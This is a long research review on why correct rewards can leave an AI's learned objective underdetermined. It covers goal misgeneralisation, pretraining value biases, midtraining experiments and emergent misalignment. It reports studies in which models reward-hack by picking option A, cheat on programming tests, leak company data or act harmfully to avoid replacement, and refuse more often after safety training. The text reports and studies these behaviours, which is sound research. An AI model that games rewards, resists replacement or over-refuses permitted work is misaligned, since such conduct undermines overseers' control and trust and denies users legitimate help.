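The uncertainty is greater when the people providing the data make mistakes of an unknown kind. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner* $p$, which turns those wants into behaviour $\pi = p(R)$. An observer sees only $\pi$. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function.

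If a chess player leaves her queen open to capture, most people conclude that she wants to win and overlooked the threat. Her moves also fit several other pairs:

- She wants nothing, and plays these moves regardless.
- She wants to make exactly the moves she makes, and does so perfectly.
- She wants to avoid exactly the moves she makes, and always does what she wants least.
- She wants to lose, and her planning works against her in exactly the way that would make a player who wanted to win play these moves.

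An assistant that believed the last account would help her lose. Watching her play more games wouldn't correct it, because each account can be extended to explain any move she makes. So Amin and Singh's solution of choosing more environments doesn't work here, because it assumes that the person behaves optimally.

A preference for simple explanations doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation. Any planner and reward that fit the behaviour can together generate it, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The first three accounts above add only a short instruction to a description of the behaviour, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. The sensible account has to specify the player's wishes and her weaknesses separately, so it is probably longer. Reversing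 both the wishes and the planner adds only a few symbols. Part of this argument is informal, since program length depends on the programming language and one could design a language that favours the sensible account.

The same problem affects preference labels. A rater who chooses a flattering answer may like flattery or may have mistaken it for honesty, and more choices of the same kind wouldn't show which. But people routinely infer what others want, and they often agree about who is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as a sign that people share assumptions about what others want and the mistakes they make. A program could use the same assumptions, but it couldn't derive them from behaviour alone.

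### From a reward function to an objective

CoinRun had none of these problems. The designers knew what they wanted and wrote the reward themselves. The agent received 10 for touching the coin, which ended the episode, and 0 for everything else. The reward was correct in every level, but after 200 million time steps of training, the agent had learned to run to the end of the level.

The agent might have learned to head for the tall wall behind the coin rather than to run to the end of the level. Moving the coin couldn't distinguish between these two objectives, so the researchers built levels in which the agent could pass through the wall. It kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall.

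The agent had a second network, a *critic*, which learned to predict future reward and helped train the network that chose the actions. The critic gave its highest values to positions next to the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The two networks had learned different proxies from the same rewards, so at least in this case, there is no single answer to what the agent had learned to pursue.

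Other games in the same study produced similar results. In one, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When the experimenters then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time, excluding mazes where the red line was in the way. Seeking either the colour or the shape would have earned the reward in training, and the network evidently favoured colour.

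In another game, an agent needed keys to open chests and earned a reward only for opening a chest. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the test levels had twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys, although half of them were useless. The researchers suggest that collecting keys was easier to learn partly because it happened more often than opening chests. If so, a sparse reward can affect which proxy an agent adopts as well as how fast it learns.

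### How many discriminating levels are enough

The researchers then varied the share of CoinRun training levels in which the coin was randomly placed. When that share was 2%, or about 2,000 of 100,000 levels, agents went for the coin far more reliably in the test, and larger shares helped further. This didn't require more rewards in total.

In a maze with cheese in the upper right corner, the agent was slower to change. The experimenters scattered the cheese over a gradually larger region around the corner. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, even though the corner no longer predicted the cheese's exact position.

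*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) helps explain why a few discriminating levels may not be enough. Suppose 1% of training mazes have the cheese away from its usual corner, and an agent scores 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 otherwise. An agent that always goes to the corner averages 0.99. If training stops once an agent is within 0.02 of the best possible average, it may stop with this agent. In general, let $\alpha$ be the share of discriminating levels and $\varepsilon$ the largest shortfall from the best average at which training can stop. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, a policy that pursues the proxy can count as successfully trained. The theorem shows only that this can happen, so it is consistent with the success of 2% discriminating levels in CoinRun.

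The same researchers propose training on whichever levels the agent handles worst. They measure this by its *regret*:

$$\text{regret} = \text{best possible return} - \text{agent's return}$$

An agent that ignores the cheese has no regret when the cheese is in the corner and high regret when it is elsewhere. A program that searches for high regret will therefore keep moving the cheese until the agent starts to follow it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that ideal training of this kind produces an agent that pursues the true goal in every level the program could have chosen. In their grid-world experiments, agents trained with existing methods of this kind misgeneralised less than agents trained on random levels, but still sometimes failed.

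This weakens the claim that somebody has to arrange each discriminating situation by hand, because the program finds them without anyone needing to know in advance which proxy the agent has learned. However, the proof assumes that the necessary levels are available for training and that the reward is correct in all of them. Checking whether a mouse has reached some cheese is easy, but if the search produced a request that sets a user's wishes against a stranger's interests, people might still disagree about the correct reward.

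A learner may also notice an ambiguity without receiving any new rewards. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent was trained on levels with coins at the right-hand end, then continued to learn without reward information in levels where the coins had been moved. The paper reports that it went on to collect the coins. The agent could learn from the new levels that coins and walls can be in different places, but not which of them had earned the reward, so the preference for coins must have come from the algorithm's design.

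### Language models that learned to choose A

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) repeated the idea with language models in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They turned grade-school maths problems into 1,266 multiple-choice questions and trained models on them with GRPO. The correct answer was always option A in one version of the training set, while the other version used the same questions with the correct answer in a random position. The reward depended on the format and on whether the chosen option was correct, so choosing the correct option never reduced the reward in either version.

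A model that solves every problem and a model that always chooses A earn the same rewards on all 1,266 questions in the first version, where A is always correct. In the second version, where the answers are shuffled, they earn different rewards on roughly 950 questions. The researchers then tested the trained models on 135 new questions with shuffled answers. The eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 31% after training on the A-only questions, compared with 82% after training on the shuffled ones. The model trained on the A-only questions chose A 94% of the time, up from 26%.

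The larger Qwen2.5 models, however, stayed accurate and rarely fell back on A, even though their rewards were just as ambiguous about the objective. Results for the same model also varied with the random seed. Both findings would be expected if feedback does not determine which objective a model learns, and the outcome depends on the model's starting point and chance variation in training.

The models still had some ability to do the maths, much as the CoinRun agent kept its skill at dodging enemies. Qwen2.5's three-billion-parameter version often worked out the correct number and then chose A anyway. In one printed example, the model explicitly rejects A before selecting it. It is uncertain how often this happened, because a program that compared the numbers found it in 19% of answers, while a language model used as a judge found it in 66%.

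The habit also spread beyond maths. On 50 general-knowledge questions, the smallest strongly affected Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters, chose A 77% of the time instead of 27%. Given a choice between a harmful option and honest work, it picked the harmful option in 84% of samples when that was A, but never when it was B. The habit was strong enough to override the model's usual answer, even though the model had no preference for harm.

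Another 200 training steps on shuffled maths questions removed the habit of choosing A in some models but not in others. In two runs, the same Qwen model still chose A on about 84% of the general-knowledge questions. Answers to shuffled maths questions show whether a model is solving the problems or choosing A, but not whether it has dropped the habit everywhere or only for maths.

This experiment is weaker evidence about goals than about habits. Choosing A takes no planning, and few people would call it an objective. The training also began by asking for only a letter, with no room for written working, which probably made the models more likely to learn the shortcut. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, and the larger Qwen models resisted the shortcut, so it is unclear how far the result extends to leading systems. The experiment does show that correct rewards can leave a language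 model's behaviour as underdetermined as a game-playing agent's.

### Reward as one candidate among many

An agent's objective could be reward itself, and training feedback has particular trouble ruling this out. *Reward is not the optimization target*, by Turner, defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. Developers can't train this preference away by putting the agent in situations where the two conflict, because pursuing reward earns more of it there. Correcting the reward to match the task removes the conflict, but then an agent that wants reward and an agent that wants to complete the task earn the same feedback again.

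Turner argues that we should not expect training to produce reward optimisers just because they do well in every situation. In his view, a reward only strengthens whatever led to the rewarded act, as with his rubbish-collecting agent, and the agent's reasoning need not involve reward at all. If the agent worked in a room with blue walls, nobody would expect it to end up wanting blue walls, and Turner sees no better reason to expect it to want reward.

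He also rejects the argument that agents will come to want reward because training selects for those that get a lot of it. Training selects just as strongly for whatever accompanies reward, and human evolution shows that selecting for something need not produce a desire for it. Some theorems guarantee that a learner will end up maximising its reward, but they require it to explore every option thoroughly, and a real agent that tried everything even once would soon destroy itself.

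Turner's argument supports distinguishing the reward function from the objective a network learns. It doesn't let developers predict that objective, which depends on the patterns of thought the network already has when rewards begin. An agent trained from scratch starts with no concept of reward to strengthen, while a language model's training data includes a great deal of text about AI systems that seek reward. Turner has since said that he overlooked this in 2022. He now considers reward-seeking more likely, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it spontaneously.

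Critics reply that language models already optimise reward, citing models that cheat on programming tasks. Turner answers that a model that writes the expected test results into its code has found an unintended way to pass, which is different from wanting the reward itself. When Anthropic tried to lead Claude in stages towards rewriting its own reward function, Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. Even a model that writes in its reasoning that it wants a higher reward may mean only that it wants to do well, or may want the reward as a means to something else.

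## What predicting text teaches about values

The patterns of thought that rewards strengthen in a language model come mostly from text, which is full of people's judgements. Suppose a reader tells an advice column that her sister lent her money for the rent, but she spent it on a holiday and would rather not tell her sister. To predict the reply, a model has to expect the columnist to recommend telling the sister, and probably to mention trust. Pretraining corrects the model at every token of that reply.

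The strongest objection to the claim that training fixes beliefs more tightly than goals is that the dense signal from predicting text carries information about values as well as about physics. A language model therefore already represents honesty, kindness and fairness in some detail before it receives any reward, and rewards only have to select among these values.

### How text can settle what feedback leaves open

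Forethought's essay *How important is the model spec if alignment fails?* tentatively suggests that training is likely to instil values that are common in pretraining text, because a model would only have to learn a "pointer" to a detailed part of its world model.

A pointer could save a lot of feedback. Picking out one of 1,024 equally likely objectives takes 10 bits, but 2 bits are enough if pretraining has already raised its probability to one in four. After some feedback $F$, an ideal observer's odds between two objectives are

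$$\frac{P(G_1 \mid F)}{P(G_2 \mid F)} = \frac{P(G_1)}{P(G_2)} \times \frac{P(F \mid G_1)}{P(F \mid G_2)}$$

The first fraction on the right is the odds before the feedback, and the second compares how well the two objectives predict the feedback. When both predict it equally well, the second fraction is 1 and the odds stay as they were after pretraining. Text could therefore determine the objective when rewards can't distinguish between the two. It could also determine the wrong one if the text made flattery more likely than honesty. The formula is only a rough guide to what gradient descent will do.

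### The case that alignment generalises further than capabilities

Some researchers think the situation is more favourable than the objection implies. They expect a system's understanding of what is good to extend to new situations more reliably than its ability to bring it about, and they give five reasons.

One sign that predicting text teaches a model about human values is that reward models are easy to build. Developers can often turn a language model into a reward model by adding a small network, or even a single weighted sum, that takes the model's internal activity as input. If such a small addition is enough to predict human preferences, the language model must already represent most of the information needed to predict them. Language models also judge whether acts are ethical about as well as people do, or at least not obviously worse.

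Uncertainty is also easier to handle in judgement than in action. A system that is uncertain whether an outcome would be good can treat it as bad, and usually loses little by avoiding it, but a system that can't yet build a bridge has to learn how and get the details right. This caution only helps when the system detects its own uncertainty. A reward model trained on the ratings of judges who like flattery will mistakenly score flattery highly, with no sign of uncertainty.

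The next reason comes from the theory of computation, where checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. A student can follow a proof that took a mathematician years to find. The comparison is less convincing for values, because mathematicians agree on what makes a proof valid, but people may approve a plan whose faults they can't see.

The last two reasons come from human life. The first is the claim that most human problems arise because people don't know what they want or can't achieve it, and few arise because people mistake a bad situation for a good one. The second is that young children know what they want long before they can get it. But the observation about children is weak evidence of how easily an AI learns to want what its developers want, because an AI, unlike a child, has to acquire someone else's wants.

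The conclusion is that values are fairly simple, and that a model learning about the world needs almost no extra training to learn them, because people discuss them so much. Even on this view, three problems remain: deciding which values to instil, making those values control an agent that doesn't plan towards an explicit goal, and stopping a powerful policy from exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

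### Representing a value and being moved by it

The second problem is the objection's main weakness. A system *represents* a value if its internal activity carries information about what someone who holds that value would approve of. It is *moved* by the value if that information pushes its choices towards what that person would approve of. A system can represent a value without being moved by it, just as an anthropologist can predict which acts a village will condemn without condemning any of them herself.

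Pretraining rewards a model for representing every value that appears in the text. The model lowers its loss by predicting a fraudster's email to a pensioner and also by predicting the bank's warning about such emails. To predict both well, it has to represent what the fraudster wants and what the bank wants. Learning the fact that people resent being cheated improves the model's world model, but is compatible with the model having almost any objective.

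A reward model only has to represent values, because all it does is output judgements. Reward models are easy to build, which shows that judgements are easy to extract from a language model, but a policy trained on those judgements may not adopt the values they reflect as its own goals. A model that knows what people value also won't necessarily correct its own values to match, since it would first need the goal of doing so.

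Pretraining is still relevant to a model's objectives. A pretrained model can imitate many characters, some more readily than others. Later training starts from these tendencies, and experiments can measure how much of them remains afterward.

### Love, freedom and the base model

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, looked for such tendencies in reward models. They asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. A reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love". One built on Meta's Llama scored "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

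The pattern held across ten leading reward models and 54 versions of the question. Llama-based models ranked words for *agency*, such as "success" and "skills", higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked words for *communion*, such as "friends" and "relationships", higher. The preferences reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever. The same difference appeared in the probabilities that the underlying language models gave these words, including in the versions that had only been through pretraining.

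They then trained reward models from small Llama and Gemma models, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed early in training, stabilised about a third of the way through, and never closed. In runs with between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from another dataset, more data reduced the gap, but mitigating it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both the Llama and Gemma ones after 100,000 pairs. A pair of reward models from another team showed a striking gap even after more than 630,000 pairs. However, that team had used a method designed to preserve the language model's original abilities, which may have preserved its leanings too.

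At the rough estimate of 0.36 bits per label, 100,000 labels carry about 36,000 bits, but few of those bits are likely to be about love or freedom. A label on two answers to a programming question, for example, may carry information about clarity or correctness but none about communion. These values may therefore have changed slowly because few labels concerned them, and not only because pretraining had fixed them firmly.

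The starting model can affect the final policy by a second route. A common form of reinforcement learning penalises the policy for moving away from the starting model, and its ideal solution is

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_x}\, \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the starting model, $r$ is the reward, $\beta$ sets how strongly the reward counts, and $Z_x$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the starting model is twice as likely to answer "love" as "freedom" and both earn the same reward, the trained model will also be twice as likely to answer "love". To make the two equally likely, $\beta$ times the reward for "freedom" must exceed $\beta$ times the reward for "love" by about 0.69. A bias in the starting model therefore persists wherever the reward is neutral, and it may also have shaped the reward.

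One-word answers are a limited measure of values, and neither "love" nor "freedom" is a wrong answer. Still, the experiments show that models already have leanings before they are trained on preference labels. This supports the objection's premise that pretraining shapes values, but it also means developers may get leanings they never chose.

### Two reasons to like cream cheese

Developers can try to choose those leanings by adding text. Korbak and colleagues found in 2023 that pretraining language models in line with human preferences worked better than aligning them afterwards, as Christian and colleagues recount. More recent experiments mostly use *midtraining*, in which a pretrained model trains on a large set of specially written documents before it learns to act as an assistant.

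In *Model Spec Midtraining*, an Anthropic project, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) wrote two documents that gave different reasons for the same taste in cheese. One said that an AI should prefer cream cheese to Brie because it values affordable, accessible things. The other gave American culture as the reason. The researchers generated a varied set of texts about each explanation and trained one eight-billion-parameter Llama model on each set. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train both models on the same conversations, in which an assistant expressed its preferences about cheese.

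The first model then preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion, and the second endorsed more pro-American positions on economics and culture. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations showed these preferences less strongly. The conversations fitted both values equally well, so the difference between the two models came from the earlier documents, as the odds formula would suggest.

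Density alone didn't determine the model's value in either stage. The fine-tuning was dense, with a loss at every token of the example answers, but a million tokens about cream cheese could have taught a model exactly how to phrase its preference without settling whether the preference came from thrift or patriotism. The documents that did settle this were also dense, but they did so by giving a reason for the preference.

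Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the cheese experiment on six models and found a weaker pattern. They pointed out that documents praising America might simply make a model more pro-American, whether or not it ever reads about cheese. To isolate the effect of combining the two stages, they calculated

$$T_{\text{both}} - T_{\text{cheese}} - T_{\text{documents}} + T_{\text{neither}}$$

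where each $T$ is the strength of the value after the training named. Suppose a pro-America score is 0.40 after neither stage, 0.45 after cheese alone, 0.60 after documents alone, and 0.65 after both. The result is zero. The documents changed the model's politics, but the cheese conversations did no more to it than they would have done without them.

Of the twelve results, two for each model, six were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five were indistinguishable from zero. The Llama model showed the combined effect for America but not for affordability, while a Mistral model showed the reverse. The reproduction suggests that the clean split in the original experiment depends a good deal on the model, but it isn't decisive, because each result came from a single training run and the team had to reconstruct some of the data.

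### Documents whose effect fades

Li and colleagues also tested a more serious case, self-preservation. They wrote principles with reasons why an AI should accept being replaced, and midtrained two Qwen models on documents about these principles. They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary conversations that followed the principles. In the test, each model worked as a company's email agent, discovered that it might be replaced, and could do something harmful to prevent this, such as leaking company data. The average rate of harmful behaviour fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other.

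OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports a much less encouraging result. Its documents came from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which used language models to write about a billion tokens of text on AI behaviour for roughly 500 dollars. OpenAI made three versions of a model about the size of its o4-mini. It trained one on 230,000 documents about fictional AIs that behaved well, another on the same number about AIs that behaved badly, and the third on neither. It then trained all three to reason, using supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and similar tasks.

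On multiple-choice questions resembling the documents, the three versions ranked in the expected order, and the one trained on stories about well-behaved AIs gave the best answers. In open-ended chat, the two versions trained on the documents did about equally well on most tests, and both did at least as well as the version trained without them. On one test of concern for human wellbeing, the version trained on stories about badly behaved AIs behaved better than the one trained on stories about well-behaved AIs. In tests where the models acted as agents, the three did not differ significantly on average.

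The researchers suggest that both kinds of story may have made alignment a more prominent topic for the model, which then learned good behaviour faster during reinforcement learning, but they don't claim to have a good explanation.

| | Li and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Discussions of an AI's principles and the reasons for them | Stories, articles and lectures about good or bad fictional AIs |
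| Later training | Conversations that follow the same principles | Mathematics, programming and reasoning, with no safety training |
| Agentic tests | Harmful acts to avoid replacement | Covert rule-breaking and impossible programming tasks |
| Result | Large fall in harmful behaviour | No significant average difference |

The amount of text probably doesn't explain the difference, since OpenAI used about 340 million tokens and Li and colleagues used 41 million when they measured how the method scales. Later training is a more likely explanation. OpenAI's later training included no examples of the good behaviour described in the documents, so it didn't select for that behaviour. Li and colleagues found that training on documents alone was much less effective than combining them with such examples. OpenAI's experiment may therefore be closer to their documents-only condition than to their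 full method.

Heavy training on reasoning could also have overwritten the effect. Li and colleagues found weak evidence of this. With enough fine-tuning on worked-out reasoning, one model did about as well without the documents as with them. But both versions had nearly reached zero harmful behaviour by then, so the test could no longer show a difference between them. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always erase the effects of midtraining. Baines and colleagues report that documents about Claude's constitution improved its behaviour on new agentic tests, and that the gains could survive later reinforcement learning.

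The studies also differed in subject matter. Li and colleagues wrote principles about self-preservation and tested self-preservation, so their test changed the format but kept the topic. One of OpenAI's chat tests was a blackmail scenario from the same source as Li and colleagues' email test, and the well-behaved documents did help in that scenario. An experiment that combined one study's documents with the other's later training could distinguish between these explanations, but neither team ran one.

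### A charter and a fleet of ships

Baines and colleagues also built a test in which they could vary the later training precisely. Their models assigned crews to trading voyages in an invented world. One set of documents described dispatchers who followed a charter that required them to give voyages to the qualified crews that had worked the least, and the other described dispatchers who maximised profit. The team then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 assignments where both motives led to the same choice.

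When the two motives later conflicted, the largest model (110 billion parameters) followed the charter 90% of the time after reading about the charter and chose profit 92% of the time after reading about profit. This repeats the cheese result with a larger model and a more demanding task.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 assignments (2%) with discriminating situations in which the dispatcher chose profit. The model that had read 190 million tokens about the charter now followed it only 13% of the time. In the opposite experiment, 164 choices in favour of the charter reduced the other model's profit-seeking from 92% to 46%.

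An ideal observer would also change its mind after seeing the fine-tuning data, even though only 2% of it distinguishes the two motives. The other 8,028 assignments fit both, so all of the evidence about motive in that data favoured profit. If each of the 164 choices were only twice as likely under profit-seeking, they would multiply the odds by $2^{164}$, or about $10^{49}$. The 190 million tokens about the charter don't provide comparable evidence against profit-seeking, because the documents largely repeat the same few rules.

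Checking the average quality of the data still wouldn't reveal 164 bad examples. When Baines and colleagues replicated the replacement test, they found that documents gave partial protection. With 2% of the fine-tuning examples contradicting the principles, one model behaved harmfully 31% of the time if it had been trained on the documents and 65% of the time if it hadn't. With 20% bad examples, the model trained on the documents returned to its original rate of 67%.

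The charter experiment also directly tests the difference between representing a value and acting on it. After the 164 profitable choices, the model still knew the charter's clauses, endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, and claimed to prefer following rules to making money, but its crew assignments did not match that preference. An interviewer who asked about its values would have learned what it represented but been wrong about what it would do. The fine-tuning may have changed only how the model assigned crews and not how it talked, in which case it had no single disposition for an interview to reveal.

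The kind of later training also mattered. With another model, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34% after supervised fine-tuning on the ambiguous assignments, but by only 8% after reinforcement learning on the same assignments without written reasoning. When the model reasoned in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the profitable crew. The researchers couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them. Finding the cheapest crew takes fewer steps than applying the charter, so reinforcement learning may have favoured it because it was easier to learn, like running right in CoinRun.

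Documents also had less effect on compliance with rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated. The team fine-tuned models on assignments that always followed the charter but never needed two of its seven clauses. Reading about those two clauses raised compliance with them from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. The increase was smaller when the team replaced the documents' worked examples with general descriptions. Most of these figures come from one training run in a simple invented setting. AI companies may also have better unpublished methods.

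### Narrow lessons and broad dispositions

If feedback selects among dispositions that a model already has, training on a narrow task could change its behaviour in many other areas. The clearest case is *emergent misalignment*. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained to write insecure code began to misbehave in unrelated areas. The training data was consistent with both a narrow disposition to write insecure code and a broad disposition to cause harm, and the models shifted partly towards the broad one.

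In the OpenAI study *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues reproduced the effect by fine-tuning a model on inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. The model's score fell by 0.36 on a general test of misalignment and by 0.46 on questions about its goals and behaviour, both on scales from 0 to 1. A common explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters and later training selects one. Someone who gives dangerous medical advice is more likely to be careless or malicious in general, so training on such advice selects a character with other faults.

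The selection is imprecise. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026) found that the misbehaviour was broad but uneven across questions. A model's internal activity on a question before the narrow fine-tuning partly predicted how badly it would answer afterwards, which fits the idea that pretraining had prepared some responses more than others. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) notes that open models seem far less prone to emergent misalignment than OpenAI's GPT-4o.

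Jagadeesh and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether selection also works in a good direction. They defined fifteen traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. They had a language model write difficult conversations in fields such as law, education and medicine that called for these traits, each with its own criteria for a good answer. They then replaced 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning with these conversations and compared the resulting model with one that had the same amount of ordinary training.

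The new model did better on 44 of 53 independent tests, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. A model whose added conversations were all about health still improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health. On programming tasks that can only be passed by cheating, this model's score for avoiding the cheat rose from 0.14 to 0.40.

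The most informative comparison used the same conversations with a different reward. When the researchers rewarded general helpfulness and obedience to instructions instead of the beneficial traits, the model showed no significant improvement on any of ten representative tests. It improved only when the rewards favoured the traits, so neither reading about moral difficulties nor being rewarded for responses to them was enough by itself.

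This is good evidence that a modest amount of feedback can change behaviour well beyond the situations it covers, but it doesn't establish that the feedback selected a single good character. The health conversations covered a narrow subject, but being truthful about a drug is much the same trait as being truthful about a program, and Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may share such features with the training data. The new model also refused more often, in 23.9% of alignment tests compared with 13.2%. Refusals don't explain all of the gain, because the new model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only questions that both models answered.

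The results also bear on Bushnaq's suggestion that good values would somewhat reduce a model's performance in training. The model with the added traits did at least as well as the other on tests of science, mathematics and programming. But it was rewarded partly for showing those traits, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen to them in a long training run that rewarded only correct answers.

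The effects of the beneficial training seemed to last, at least in part. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the model with this training lost only 0.08 on the misalignment test, compared with 0.36 for a model that had not yet been through any of this reinforcement learning. But this comparison doesn't rule out that a large amount of ordinary reinforcement learning might have given similar protection.

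Broad transfer isn't guaranteed either. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all of the alignment training was human feedback on chat, with no examples of the model using tools as an agent. That had been enough for models that people mainly talked to, but not for a model that worked as an agent and faced replacement. Running a smaller version of the training on a smaller model reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly before the improvement levelled off.

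## Whether feedback on every step narrows the gap

A few rewards may not change a model's behaviour everywhere, so developers can give it more feedback within each episode. A person can grade every step of a solution or write a critique of it, and a stronger model can assess every token. This *process feedback* makes an evaluative signal dense. How much information it adds depends on where the extra scores come from, because some are derived entirely from the final score.

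### Spreading one verdict over many steps

Partway through an attempt, a *value function* estimates how much reward is still to come. With a pass/fail reward, it estimates the chance that the attempt will succeed.

Suppose a model has an even chance of solving a problem, takes 20 steps and fails. The value function estimates the chance of success at 0.6 after step 11 and 0.1 after step 12, where the model divided by the wrong number. If each step's score is the change in the estimate, the first eleven steps score +0.1 in total, step 12 scores −0.5, and the last eight score −0.1 in total. The scores add up to −0.5, which is the outcome (0) minus the initial estimate (0.5), so they divide a single result among the 20 steps.

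A theorem called the data-processing inequality limits what such scores can add. Let $G$ be the objective that the feedback has to pick out, $x$ the attempts, $F$ the verdicts on them, and $D$ any dense scores that a program computes from $x$ and $F$. Then

$$I(G;D \mid x) \le I(G;F \mid x)$$

Anyone who has the attempts and the verdicts can compute the scores, so the scores give them no further information about $G$. The scores alone may give less information, since different verdicts can produce the same scores. Potential-based shaping also adds no information about the objective.

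In the original CoinRun levels, the rewards gave no information about whether the agent should want the coin or the end of the level, so no value function learned from those rewards could provide any. This includes the agent's critic, even though it estimated value at every step.

Derived scores can still speed up learning. An update based only on the verdict makes all 20 steps of the failed attempt less likely, including eleven sound ones, and it takes many more attempts for the undeserved penalties to average out. With a good value function, most of the penalty falls on step 12 immediately. But training a good value function is difficult and takes a lot of compute. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's account of how it trained its reasoning models, a value model is usually about as large as the policy, and predicting the final reward from a half-written answer is inherently difficult.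 DeepSeek used GRPO, which doesn't need a value model.

Researchers have found other ways to get step scores from outcomes. *BioPRM* (2026), a study of checking laboratory protocols, cites a 2024 result by Yuan and colleagues that a suitable reward formula lets a model trained on outcome labels assign credit to individual steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a verifier to reason in writing about a solution and then predict whether the result is correct, and rewards only the prediction. Reasoning that checks each step accurately is more likely to end in a correct prediction, so the verifier gets better at checking steps without step labels.

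The inequality allows this because the verifier's step scores draw on two sources of information, the verdicts and pretraining. The verifier starts as a language model trained on a great deal of mathematics, and training on outcomes encourages it to use what it learned from that text.

### What a person can add

A human grader can supply information that the verdict doesn't contain. If a 10,000-token episode has 20 steps and a person marks each one right or wrong, the labels carry at most 20 bits, or 0.002 bits per token. This is 20 times the limit for a single verdict, but about 1/1,500 of the 3 bits per token that Ord estimates for pretraining.

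Labels for a 20-step solution carry far fewer than 20 bits if graders stop at the first mistake. The mistake can be at any of the 20 steps, or there can be none, so there are 21 possibilities and at most $\log_2 21 \approx 4.4$ bits. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) used labels of this kind. Annotators marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, and the researchers labelled every earlier step correct and every later one incorrect. This produced 9,856 labels, but with an average of 6.3 steps per solution, the annotators' choices carried less than 4,500 bits in total.

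A written critique can carry much more information. If its tokens carry about 3 bits each, like ordinary text, a 100-token critique contains about 300 bits. Only some of those bits concern the quality of the attempt, since others reflect the critic's choice of words.

| Feedback on a 10,000-token episode | Approximate limit, in bits per token |
|---|---|
| One pass/fail verdict | 0.0001 |
| Step scores computed from that verdict | 0.0001 |
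| Position of the first mistake among 20 steps | 0.0004 |
| Separate right/wrong labels on 20 steps | 0.002 |
| A 100-token critique | 0.03 |
| A separate right/wrong label on every token | 1 |
| For comparison, pretraining text | 3 |

People can't label every token of a large training run, so any signal near the bottom of the table has to come from a program or another model.

### Right answers for wrong reasons

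Feedback on every step can matter even when it adds few bits. Uesato and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on GSM8K maths problems in two ways. In the process-based version, the model learned to imitate complete solutions written by people. In the outcome-based version, it generated its own solutions and trained on those that reached the right answer.

The process-based model gave wrong answers about as often as the outcome-based one (22.3% versus 23.5%). But among solutions with correct answers, human graders found at least one faulty step in 11.4% of the process-based model's and 19.8% of the outcome-based model's. In one example, the outcome-based model had to work out how many face masks someone uses in two days. Its solution included the line "there are 2 days in a day", but the model still multiplied by two and got the right answer.

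The gap in reasoning errors is less certain than these averages suggest. Counting only the faults that both graders found gives error rates of 4.8% and 7.9%, while counting every fault that either grader found gives 18.0% and 31.7%. The two models also differed in more than the kind of feedback they received, since one copied human text and the other learned from its own attempts.

Uesato and colleagues closed much of the gap with a reward model trained on outcome labels to predict, after each step, whether the final answer would be correct. Its predictions matched human labels of the steps 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels only 77% of the time. The researchers suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for it than working out the answer. When they trained the outcome-based model with rewards from this reward model instead of an answer check, the share of correct answers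 with faulty reasoning fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. In both cases, they also used a reward model to choose among finished answers.

They warn that this may be true only of mathematics, where a faulty step rarely helps reach the right answer. But manipulating a customer may raise the satisfaction the customer reports. A scorer trained on those reports would learn to give manipulative steps high scores, whereas a person who judged the steps directly might not.

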